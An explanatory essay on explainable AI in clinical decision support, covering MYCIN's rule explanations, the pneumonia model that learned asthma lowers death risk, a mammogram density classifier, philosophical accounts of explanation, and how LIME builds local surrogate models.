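# Explanation, Interpretation and Understanding in AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support

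## Clinical decision support and the three terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice about a particular patient's diagnosis, risk or treatment. Well-known early programs in the 1970s applied rules that their builders had collected from medical experts. Later ones calculate a patient's risk from the hospital record or classify scans and X-rays, and the newest ones answer doctors' typed questions in prose. Much of this software now uses artificial intelligence that even its makers find hard to follow. Research in explainable AI (XAI) tries to make these systems easier to follow.

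An explanation is an account of why an AI system produced its output. Interpretation is the work of making that account, or the system's internal workings, intelligible to somebody. Understanding is what the clinician or patient then grasps and can do. A doctor can receive an accurate explanation without understanding it, or feel that she understands a system because of an explanation that is wrong. Yet *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017) noted that writers on explainable AI often treat the three words as synonyms.

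Clinical decision support software comes in several kinds. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise on serious infections, held its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule was that a round, gram-negative organism is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8 on the program's own scale. A risk score reduces a patient's record to a number. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes early-warning models for sepsis and acute kidney injury. It also describes a commercial index that forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave, with no straightforward physiological reason for its output. An image classifier assigns a scan to a category, such as COVID-19 pneumonia or no pneumonia. A language-model assistant takes and generates free text, so its advice may already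 include reasons. Abgrall and colleagues list three obstacles to reliable explanation of such generative systems: the models are very complex, their owners restrict access to the internals, and there are no clear benchmarks for judging an explanation.

### What a trained model is

All of these systems except the rule-based programs use a trained model, which is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from data rather than from a programmer. The model takes inputs, such as a patient's age, temperature and laboratory results, and returns an output, usually a number. The system then compares that number with a threshold and gives advice based on the result.

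A model of pneumonia risk that Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published in 2015 shows the parts at work. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, with 46 inputs for each patient. The model looks up a risk score for each input, and for a few pairs of inputs, and adds them all to a baseline:

*s* = baseline + (score for each input) + (score for each chosen pair)

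*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds of dying and *p* is the probability of dying. A baseline death rate of about 10% corresponds to *s* = −2.197. A fever above 41.5°C adds one point or more. If everything else about the patient is average, one extra point raises *s* to −1.197 and *p* to about 23%. The model only estimates *p*, so somebody still has to decide how high it must be before a patient gets a bed. A hospital with a threshold of 15% would admit this patient, while one with a threshold of 25% would send her home. A complete answer to "why did the system flag her?" therefore has to explain the threshold as well as *p*.

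A neural network's arithmetic is just as explicit, but there is far more of it. In the standard design described by Holzinger and colleagues, units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the network's output and the desired one. Hardly anyone could tell from the weights why a particular patient scored 23%, even though anyone with access can print them.

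Such a network is an opaque model, meaning that a given person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A formula that an engineer reads easily may be opaque to the doctor who uses it, and more so to the patient. Caruana and colleagues built their model so that people could follow it directly, but the usual remedy for opaque models is a post hoc method, a procedure applied to the finished model to produce an account of its outputs. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 15 methods across 30 studies, and 12 of the methods were post hoc. Many post hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. For an intensive-care mortality score, an attribution shows the doctor which of the patient's characteristics drove the score. The counterpart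 for images is a saliency map, which marks the regions that counted most. Abgrall and colleagues recount how DeGrave and co-workers used saliency maps and other post hoc tools on classifiers of COVID-19 X-rays, and found that some classifiers relied on the letter "R" that radiographers place beside the patient's right side.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, distinguish two properties of such accounts, using terms from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Faithfulness is the degree to which an account matches what the model did. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. To test faithfulness, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend deletion tests, which remove or mask the inputs that the account rates as important.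 The prediction should then change substantially. If it hardly changes, the account was probably wrong about the model, even if it looked sensible to a doctor.

### Two questions in one "why?"

A doctor who sees a high risk score and asks "why?" may want to know why the model gave that score, why the patient is ill or at risk, or both. Rizzo and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data or the world behind the data. The best-known case in which the two answers conflict led to the pneumonia model above.

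In the mid-1990s, a large project in several institutions tested machine learning for predicting pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.) On the other dataset their lead was only about 0.02.

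The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. From one dataset, it learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The records did show this pattern, although asthma actually raises that risk. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A triage tool that relied on the pattern might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

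The team rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network but worried that it might contain similar problems they could not identify. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and so looked safe. The paper's claim that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern is an inference from the cruder rule learner having found it.

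Two decades later, the same pattern appeared in the readable 2015 model as a negative score for asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. For these two, Caruana and colleagues only suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause.

Suppose the 2015 model, before any repair, gives an asthmatic patient a low score and her doctor asks why. "Because she has asthma" is a correct and fully faithful answer if the question is about the model, since the asthma score is one of the numbers in the sum. But the same answer is false if the question is about the patient, because asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

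The account is also true of the world in a limited sense, since these patients did die less often. Whether it is an error depends on how the model is used. The pattern holds for asthmatics who receive the care that asthmatics were then receiving. In his later slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use and good for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under existing care. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know what would happen without it, and the records hold few such cases.

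The two answers can also differ without conflicting. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for readmission to hospital within 30 days, and it gave one patient a probability of 0.93. The six largest contributions came from drugs the patient had received, among them prednisone, etoposide and doxorubicin. Together they add about 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by more than four (the paper's figure, "triple", is too low). Those drugs explain the score, but the patient's likely return has a different explanation, a cancer that may not be responding to aggressive chemotherapy. The model contains no statement of this, and Caruana and colleagues leave the inference to the human expert. They also warn against reading the inputs' scores causally. Correlated inputs share credit, so adding or removing one and retraining the model shifts the scores of the others,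 whereas the effect of asthma on the lungs does not depend on which inputs a dataset includes.

Abgrall and colleagues mention a starker example, a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. No doctor would think the visit caused the death. The asthma score is more dangerous because asthma could plausibly affect survival, so a hurried reader may mistake a fact about the model for a medical finding. The readers who recognized the problem with the asthma score relied on medical knowledge they already had. A faithful account of the model let them find the score but could not show that it was unsafe for triage. For that they needed an independent answer to the second question, which they might not have had for a less familiar disease.

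### MYCIN and its critics

The same gap had already appeared in rule-based programs, where nothing was opaque. MYCIN displayed questions for the physician to answer as it worked through a chain of goals, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the physician could request explanations during this process. If the physician typed WHY when asked whether the infection began in hospital, MYCIN displayed the goal that the question served (to find the organism's category) and the rule it was trying to apply. It also listed the conditions already established, for instance that the organism was a gram-negative rod, and the condition still open. A second WHY displayed the goal behind that goal. HOW showed how the program had established a given condition, either by naming a rule or by noting that the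 physician had entered the fact.

These accounts were faithful by construction because the program drew them from its record of every goal and every rule it had tried, with the reason for each failure. Scott and colleagues held that printing the rules in English was explanation enough, provided the rules adequately showed why the program had acted.

While building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, William Clancey was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. The plainest example in his *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a chapter that goes back to a 1983 article, is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason for the rule is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but neither fact was in the program. When a user asked WHY, MYCIN could cite the rule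 and the goal it served, but no further question would bring up the teeth. Without knowing about them, a doctor can only obey the rule or ignore it, and cannot weigh stained teeth against an infection that no other drug will treat.

Some of what was missing concerned the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had typed them in. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer could be that rule 535 comes before rule 543, which fully explains the program's behaviour but teaches the student nothing about diagnosis.

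Unlike the asthma rule, the tetracycline rule is sound medicine. But even when a program's advice is right and its account of its own reasoning is perfect, that account can leave out why the rule is correct. Clancey called this missing part the justification of the rule. He argued that for rules with a causal basis, it lies in knowledge of the disease process, which designers would have to add separately. William Swartout worked on the same problem, and with his 1983 XPLAIN system he tried to explain the knowledge base itself as well as the steps of a particular run. Clancey also reported that physicians who believed and followed such rules very often could not explain why the rules were correct, which complicates using doctors as the standard for software.

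In the same years, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) added a third demand: that a program should fit its explanations to the needs of its different users, whatever their level of expertise. This shifts attention from the explanation to the person who receives it.

### A vocabulary without agreement

After forty years of work, researchers still disagree about what the terms mean. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, collected 16 sets of definitions from the machine-learning literature and found that they conflict, above all over "interpretable" and "explainable". Some authors, including the computer scientist Tim Miller, equate the two. More authors distinguish them, but they draw the distinction differently. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, uses "interpretability" for answers to "why?" and "explainability" for answers to "how?". According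 to Ebraheem and colleagues, Leilani Gilpin and her co-authors use "explainability" for answers to "why?" and associate "interpretability" with internal processes. Rogha cites Gilpin's definition of an explanation as an answer to "why" questions, but one paragraph later presents the opposite usage as if it followed from that definition. Within medicine, *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) treats interpretability as one of four components of explainability.

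| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rogha | Answers "why?": how the output relates to the inputs | Answers "how?": the internal procedure behind the output |
| Gilpin, as reported by Ebraheem and colleagues | Putting the internal processes into a form people can understand | Answers "why?" or "why not?" about the system's behaviour |
| Miller, as reported by Graziani and colleagues | How far an observer can understand the cause of a decision | Equated with interpretability |
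| Abgrall and colleagues | How far a person can understand the internal mechanisms | Techniques, typically post hoc, that make an opaque model's decisions understandable |
| Combi and colleagues | How far a user can intuit the cause of a decision and predict results | The overlap of interpretability, understandability, usability and usefulness |

A neural network that reads chest X-rays and comes with a saliency map is explainable but not interpretable by Abgrall's definitions. By Rogha's, the map serves interpretability because it relates output to input, but the system lacks explainability. Miller uses the two terms interchangeably. On Combi's account, the system can't be called explainable until it is known whether doctors find it usable and useful. A hospital that writes "must be explainable" into a contract could therefore get four different things. Lawyers have no settled usage to borrow,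 since Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, found no common taxonomy within data science or between data science and law.

The term "interpretation" is also ambiguous. Holzinger and colleagues cite Grégoire Montavon and co-authors, who define interpretation as mapping an abstract concept inside a model onto something an expert can perceive. Rizzo and colleagues use the word for the meaning that people attach to evidence from a model, so for them interpretation is part of every explanation rather than a separate task.

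Each of these usages is a legitimate choice of words, but an argument that switches between them can go wrong without anyone noticing. From here on, an *explanation* is an account of why or how something came about and, unless stated otherwise, of why a model gave a certain output. *Interpretation of an explanation* means turning it into one that a given user can understand more easily. *Interpretation of internals* means finding out what the parts of a model represent and compute. An *interpretable model* is one built so that a person can follow how it gets from input to output without a second model. *Understanding* is a person's grasp of something, shown by what they can do with it, such as predict, assess or intervene.

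In the pneumonia case, the explanation of a low risk score is that the asthma term subtracted a certain amount from the total. Interpreting that explanation means telling the admitting doctor that the tool rates her patient as safer because of the asthma. To say what else the neural networks of the 1990s had learned, someone would have had to interpret their internals. The doctor understands the tool, at least in this respect, if she can predict that it will score the next asthmatic patient too low and admits him anyway.

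## What counts as an explanation of a model's output

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the outputs of neural networks have explanations of the ordinary kinds, which philosophers of science had worked out long before anyone asked for explainable AI. The problem, in their view, is that people cannot understand these explanations. Few people would deny that the one-page sum behind a pneumonia score explains the score, but many think neural networks are too complex for their outputs to be explained, at least until somebody invents a special method.

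### The three parts of an explanation

An explanation has three parts. The explanandum is what somebody wants explained, the explanans is what somebody offers to explain it, and a process of explanation connects the two. A small invented example has all three. Suppose a hospital program checks a patient for two findings, *a* and *b*, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It then computes:

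*z* = −3 + 2*a* + 1.5*b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The program displays an alert if *p* is at least 0.5. For a patient with both findings, *z* = −3 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.62, so the alert appears.

The explanandum is the alert. The explanans consists of the two formulas, the threshold and the patient's two findings. The process is deduction, since anyone who accepts the explanans and does the arithmetic must accept that the alert would appear. The derivation completely explains this alert. It does not explain why *a* has a weight of 2, which is a different explanandum whose explanans would be the training data and the training procedure.

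### The breast-density classifier

Erasmus and colleagues apply the philosophers' accounts to a classifier that rates the density of breast tissue on mammograms. Dense tissue raises the risk of breast cancer and can hide a tumour on the image. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built the classifier, and the hospital began using it in 2018. It sorts mammograms into the four categories of the standard BI-RADS scale: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. In a simpler two-way rating, the last two count as dense.

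The classifier is a ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolution layers, which move small grids of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. The last layer turns the results into a score for each category, and the system outputs the most probable one. The researchers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2019), their study of the system, reports that they trained it on 41,479 of these, using an experienced radiologist's original rating of each, and tested it on another 8,677. (Erasmus and colleagues give 8,977, apparently a slip.)

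| Comparison | Mammograms | Same category of four | Same two-way rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist's rating, test set | 8,677 | 77% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Five radiologists in consensus | 500 | not given | not given | 0.78 |
| Radiologists in daily practice | 10,763 | 90% | 94% | 0.85 |

The kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), come from the study, and the percentages come from MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*. According to that article, radiologists in daily practice saw the model's rating first and then accepted or rejected it, so the 90% and 94% do not measure independent agreement. The model may also have changed how radiologists rate. In *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density*, Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues (2022) compared 2017 with 2019 and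 found that the odds of a "dense" rating fell at two sites that had adopted the model and rose at one that had not.

The 77% is the more informative figure, and it is close to the rate at which human readers agree with each other. In *Diagnostic accuracy of automated ACR BI-RADS breast density classification*, two readers chose the same category in 370 of 460 cases, or 80%. Other density software has sometimes done worse. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution*, a more recent study of screening in Mexican women, found a correlation of only 0.43 with radiologists' ratings of the left breast.

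### Four accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim began the modern debate in 1948 with the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means involving laws), which holds that an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one law among the premises needed to reach its conclusion. If a steel ball rolls across a table, the explanation might be that magnets attract ferrous metals and that somebody has just brought a magnet close to the ball.

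An explanation of this kind for a density rating lists every weight and connection in the network, the pixel values of the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The rating then follows by calculation, as the alert did. Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value among the premises, but it should be left out, because including it assumes what the argument is meant to explain.

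Hempel added the inductive-statistical account for events that no law makes certain, where the explanans makes the explanandum probable. For example, a patient's *BRCA1* mutation, together with the high rate of breast cancer among carriers, explains why she has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the classifier's accuracy rather than a single rating. Details of the training procedure serve as the statistical laws and the collection of mammograms as the facts. Together they make it probable that the classifier's ratings will match those of experts.

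According to Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account (1984), we explain something by showing how causal processes and their interactions brought it about. A causal process transmits its own structure, or a mark made on it, continuously through space and time, as a sound wave does. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other. For example, noise-cancelling headphones produce a second wave, the inverse of the first, that interferes with it. In the classifier, Erasmus and colleagues count inputting the image and each layer's operations as processes, and the signals sent between nodes as interactions.

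The new mechanist account took shape around 2000 in work by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver and others. A mechanism consists of entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, from set-up conditions to a finishing point. An explanation must describe it without gaps. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, with ribosomes and messenger RNA as entities and binding as one of the activities. The classifier's entities are its nodes and layers, and its main activity is signalling. The mechanism starts with an image in a configured network and ends with a category. Erasmus and colleagues stop at the nodes and layers, though the explanation could continue down to the circuits, because nothing suggests that the ratings depend on peculiarities of the hardware.

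### The complexity thesis

From these accounts, Erasmus and colleagues derive what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which says that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. The argument has four premises:

1. If there is an explanation of something, then it is explainable.
2. Whether an account is an explanation depends on what its explanans contains and how that connects to the explanandum. It does not depend on whether anybody finds the account clear or satisfying.
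3. More detail in the explanans, if it is true and relevant, leaves the connection intact.
4. The outputs of neural networks have explanations of the four kinds.

It follows that a density rating is no less explainable for depending on millions of weights.

The third premise is easy to check for deductions. In the alert program, we can replace the formula for *z* with three lines: *h*₁ = 2*a* − 1, *h*₂ = 1.5*b* − 2, and *z* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. For the same patient, *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = −0.5, so *z* is still 0.5 and the alert still follows. We could keep adding lines, including the nonlinear steps of a real network, and the derivation would still be a deduction. But it would soon become useless to a human reader. Reading out a million weights at one per second would take more than eleven days without a break, and nobody could hold them all in mind.

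Irrelevant or false additions harm an explanation. In an old example from philosophy, someone says that a spoonful of salt dissolved because it was hexed and hexed salt always dissolves. If they add that all salt dissolves, the hex is irrelevant, and Erasmus and colleagues would call this a bad explanation but still an explanation. If they claim that *only* hexed salt dissolves, the account is false and explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues see no equivalent of the hex in an accurate network, because the network's complexity helps produce its outputs.

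Premise 3 is harder to defend for statistical explanations. Hempel required a statistical explanation to make the event highly probable. Suppose a woman with a *BRCA1* mutation develops breast cancer, and we add the true and relevant fact that surgeons had already removed both breasts as a precaution. The fuller account makes her cancer improbable, so by Hempel's rule it no longer explains why she has it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that such an explanation is less successful but is still an explanation, which is a looser standard than Hempel's. The problem matters little for single ratings, because the deductive account covers them without relying on probability.

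### Whether an explanation needs an audience

Premise 2 leaves out the person who asked for the explanation. Bas van Fraassen treated explanations as answers to why-questions that people ask in a particular context, and Peter Achinstein tied them to the act of explaining something to somebody. In *Scientific Explanation*, Potochnik says an explanation must depict what in the world is responsible for what is being explained, and must be able to create human understanding in its audience.

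Suppose the classifier rates a mammogram as heterogeneous and a radiologist asks why. She may well want to know why the rating was heterogeneous rather than scattered, because the line between dense and non-dense breasts runs between those two categories. By 2022, according to Dontchos and colleagues, 38 US states required that patients be told if their breasts were dense. The full derivation of the output shows that "heterogeneous" got the higher score, but it does not identify what made the difference. Pragmatists, who include the audience in their definition of explanation, would say that her question is still unanswered.

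Erasmus and colleagues give three replies. First, people can choose whichever of the four accounts suits their purpose, so context can matter without being part of the definition. Second, pragmatists accept the three-part structure and only add to it. Third, on most current theories, understanding something requires an explanation of it and a further achievement by the person, who can fail to understand even a correct explanation.

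The third reply works against the view that an account stops being an explanation whenever a listener fails to follow it. I doubt that it works against Potochnik, who requires only that an explanation be able to produce understanding. A textbook proof meets that requirement even if half the class can't follow it. A printout of every weight in the classifier might not meet it for any reader. The claim that understanding requires an explanation does not show that an explanation can be unintelligible to everybody.

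### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's 2003 account adds the requirement that an explanation should show what the outcome depends on, and so what would have happened if things had been different. This excludes the hex from the explanation of why the salt dissolved, since the salt would have dissolved without it. It also excludes irrelevant premises from the explanation of the alert. If we add the premise that the patient's surname begins with M, the deduction remains valid, but changing the surname would not affect the alert. Removing finding *a* lowers *p* to 0.18, and removing *b* lowers it to 0.27. Either change would have prevented the alert, so both findings belong in the explanation.

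Erasmus and colleagues accept that this approach may be useful, but object that Woodward wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying than those the older accounts provide. They think depth makes an explanation better but is not required for something to count as an explanation. They could have conceded more with little damage to their argument, because anyone who has the network and the image can answer what-if questions about a rating by altering some pixels and running the network again, however large it is. Woodward's requirement improves on the deductive account by excluding irrelevant premises, and it does not undermine the complexity thesis.

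The idea that explanation is about what-if questions is compatible with concern for the audience. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) combines this idea with a formal theory of conversation. It describes earlier pragmatic proposals, including those of van Fraassen, Achinstein and Potochnik, as programmatic and informal. The paper does not endorse a claim often associated with van Fraassen, that nothing distinguishes explanation from other kinds of communication.

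Some explainable-AI methods already give what-if answers. A typical answer is that the score would have been different if certain inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez objects that such methods show how to change the output but not why it changes, and that many of them wrongly treat the inputs as causally independent. The second objection holds for patients but not for the model. A patient's creatinine and urine output may well change together, but a user can lower the creatinine value in the software and leave urine output alone, and the resulting score still shows how the model responds to those inputs.

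### Páez's case against "explainable"

Páez also argues that the complexity thesis itself is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because everything that happens has an explanation in that sense. Erasmus and colleagues reject this reading too. They mean explanations that people give, in words or symbols, and they do not think that anyone who calls for explainable AI is asking only that causes exist. Páez argues that the thesis is false if it means that somebody can always give a *true* account of what produced the output. Philosophers call the requirement that an explanation be true "factivity".

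He mainly argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings of a network's weights can perform equally well and the training data do not determine which one is in use. That is a real problem for someone who has only the data and the outputs. But the hospital runs one particular file, and whoever holds it can read the weights and recompute the rating. If a vendor keeps the file secret, the hospital cannot get the true account, but the reason is commercial. The same would be true of a secret formula with three numbers in it.

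Páez appealed to randomness in an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, writing that many opaque models are stochastic because chance enters into the selection of data, the training and the evaluation. Chance during training helps to explain why the network ended up with these weights, but it does not prevent anyone from deriving a rating from them. The later chapter itself grants that a trained model does not behave stochastically. If a system draws random numbers while it runs, as many language models do when choosing words, a complete derivation also needs a record of those draws.

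Other objections do more damage, though mostly to the fit between the classifier and the four accounts:

- **Laws.** Hempel's laws had to be general, while a description of a trained network is a long list of particular facts about one artefact. Páez is right that this isn't a law in Hempel's sense. The list does entail an output for every image that anyone could feed to the classifier, so the deduction goes through, but strictly speaking it is no longer *nomological*.
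- **Statistics.** A high success rate gives us reason to expect a correct rating. It does not explain how the system reached this one, and Erasmus and colleagues had to change the explanandum to make the account fit.
- **Causes.** The signals between nodes are numbers, so Salmon's physical processes apply to them only by analogy. The hardware does contain real causes, but Páez thinks that nobody could match them to the network's mathematical operations. That goes too far, since engineers design chips so that particular electrical states represent particular numbers.
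- **Whole models.** All four accounts explain particular facts or events. Someone who asks how the classifier works in general, rather than why it gave one rating, needs a different kind of account.

Despite these objections, a narrower claim is still true. Anyone with a finished model's weights and input can give a true deductive explanation of a single output, however complex the model is. This claim is not trivial, but it is much less than most people want when they ask for explainable AI.

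According to Páez, people who ask for an explanation of a model want to understand it, and he would rename the field "understandable AI". He doubts that researchers will agree on a definition of explanation for machine learning. The word means little if it covers anything that makes a model easier to grasp, whereas researchers can test whether a doctor understands a system by seeing what she can do with it. His proposal would also allow helpful accounts that are not strictly true. He rejects van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories as alternatives because he thinks they lack objectivity.

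The new name would suit much of the field's work. I would keep the old word for accounts of why a model produced an output, because we need some way to say that such an account is false. A heat map might help a radiologist predict the classifier's next rating and still be wrong about which pixels produced this one. If we ask only whether she understands the system better, we may never check whether the map is right about the pixels.

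### What the thesis buys and what it costs

The advantage of the thesis is that a reader's reaction cannot settle whether an explanation is correct. A derivation may be true even if no radiologist could work through all of it. The thesis also makes "too complex to explain" a poor excuse for a vendor, who can archive the weights, exact input, threshold and software version needed to derive an old alert. Erasmus and colleagues argue that if complexity reduces anything, it reduces people's understanding, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is misnamed.

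Asking for a model that is "explainable" in this sense is no longer useful, because the readable pneumonia model of 2015 and the neural networks of the 1990s are equally explainable. The team that rejected those networks could in principle have derived every score from the weights, but the derivations would not have eased their worry about hidden patterns like the asthma one. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their thesis counts many bad or dissatisfying explanations as explanations, and they propose interpreting these for the people who need them.

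## Interpretation as turning one explanation into a plainer one

Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to make it more understandable. The person starts with an explanation that somebody cannot follow, the interpretandum, and produces an easier one, the interpretans. The process of interpretation has to show how the second explanation relates to the first, because otherwise the easier one might have nothing to do with the explanation it replaces.

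For the breast-density classifier, the interpretandum could be the derivation of one rating from millions of weights. The interpretans could be a picture that shows roughly which pixels led to the rating "dense", which a radiologist can take in at a glance. Erasmus and colleagues call a network interpretable if somebody can provide such an interpretation. This is a weaker requirement than that people can follow the model without help.

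### Total or partial

A total interpretation changes every part of an explanation: the explanandum, the explanans and the process that connects them. Suppose an explanation of the classifier uses a variable *v* throughout, and its conclusion is that *v* is relevant to the classification of breast tissue. A reader who doesn't know what *v* stands for learns little from it. Somebody then investigates the system's set-up and finds that *v* stands for "radiologically white tissue", which is tissue that looks white on the mammogram. Replacing *v* with those words everywhere produces a new explanation, whose conclusion is that the presence of radiologically white tissue is relevant.

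A partial interpretation keeps the explanandum and changes only the explanans or the process. In the invented alert program, a nurse can explain the same alert without the exponential by counting 2 points for finding *a* and 1.5 for finding *b*. The alert appears whenever the total is at least 3, so it appears for a patient with both findings, whose total is 3.5.

Total interpretation is riskier because a reader may end up understanding something other than what she asked about. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that an explanation in terms of radiological whiteness could become one in terms of tissue density, provided someone can justify the substitution. But tumours, like dense tissue, look white on a mammogram, so a radiologist who accepts the substitution without checking could misread the classifier on the images where a mistake would do most harm.

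### Local or global

One explanation is local relative to another if it explains a subset of the outputs that the other explains. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has learned to return the absolute value of its input, so that both −1 and 1 give 1. The explanation of all its outputs uses the function *h*(*x*) = |*x*|. Someone who is only interested in positive inputs can use *f*(*x*) = *x* instead, because the two functions agree there. This local explanation is simpler and correct for every output it covers. It would be wrong for an input of −1, but negative inputs are outside its scope.

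On this definition, an account is local only relative to a broader one. An account of how the classifier rates the mammograms of women under 50 is local compared with an account of all its ratings, but global compared with an account of one woman's rating. In practice, "local" usually means that the account covers a single prediction. Erasmus and colleagues note that such an account can be reduced to a list of the input features that most affected the output.

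### Approximate or isomorphic

The function *f*(*x*) = *x* matches the absolute value perfectly for positive inputs, but a simple function can rarely match a neural network so well. If *f* is the network and *g* is the simpler function, a common measure of the mismatch is the squared error, added up over a set *X* of inputs:

error = ∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*, for *x* in *X*

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out and makes large errors count for more. The result depends heavily on the choice of *X*. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model estimates a patient's risk of death from temperature *t* alone:

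*f*(*t*) = 0.02 + 0.01(*t* − 37)²

The risk is lowest at 37°C, where it is 2%, and rises in both directions. For a patient at 39°C, a plainer account is the straight line that touches the curve at that point:

*g*(*t*) = 0.06 + 0.04(*t* − 39)

| Temperature | Model, *f* | Straight line, *g* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 39.5°C | 0.0825 | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| 35°C | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

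Near 39°C, the line gives the doctor a useful rule that each extra degree adds about four percentage points of risk. At 35°C, the line predicts an impossible negative risk, although the model predicts the same risk as at 39°C. A doctor who remembered only that hotter patients are at greater risk would think a dangerously cold patient was at the lowest risk. The line's squared error is 0.00000125 between 38.5 and 39.5°C, and about 17,000 times as large between 35 and 41°C.

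An isomorphic interpretation replaces an explanation with an exactly equivalent one in a more familiar form. For example, a small network could compute the absolute value as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), using a nonlinear step common in real networks. The instruction "if the number is negative, drop the minus sign" gives the same output for every input, and most people would find it easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues point out that someone can understand one form without understanding an equivalent one, just as a person who understands an English sentence may not understand its translation. This is also why restating an explanation in a more familiar form can help people understand it.

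### How LIME builds a local surrogate

The straight line at 39°C is a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single input. A well-known method for building such surrogates is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works with any model, because it uses only the model's outputs. One of their illustrations is a model that predicts flu from a patient's symptoms. LIME would proceed as follows:

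1. It describes the case in parts that a person can recognize, and codes each part as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The parts might be symptoms, the words of a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. The model itself may use quite different inputs.
2. It makes many variants of the case by keeping a random selection of the parts and switching off the others. One variant might be the same patient without the headache.
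3. It runs the original model on every variant and records the outputs.
4. It gives each variant *z* a weight, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the variant and the original case, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a weighted sum *g* with at most *K* parts, so that the total of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the variants is small. It first selects the *K* parts with a statistical method called Lasso, then calculates their weights by least squares.

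The user then sees a short list in which, for the flu patient, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values from game theory, also produces a local account.

The weights in step 4 determine what "near" means. If σ is one degree in the temperature example, a variant at 39.5°C has a weight of 0.78, while one at 35°C has a weight of about 0.0000001. The gap between line and model is 64 times as large at 35°C, yet after weighting it adds only about 1/1,700 as much to the total error. Low temperatures therefore have almost no influence on the line. If every temperature from 35 to 41°C counted equally, the best-fitting line would rise by only two percentage points per degree instead of four. Both slopes are correct results of the same procedure on the same model, so a doctor who sees only one needs to know how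 wide the neighbourhood was.

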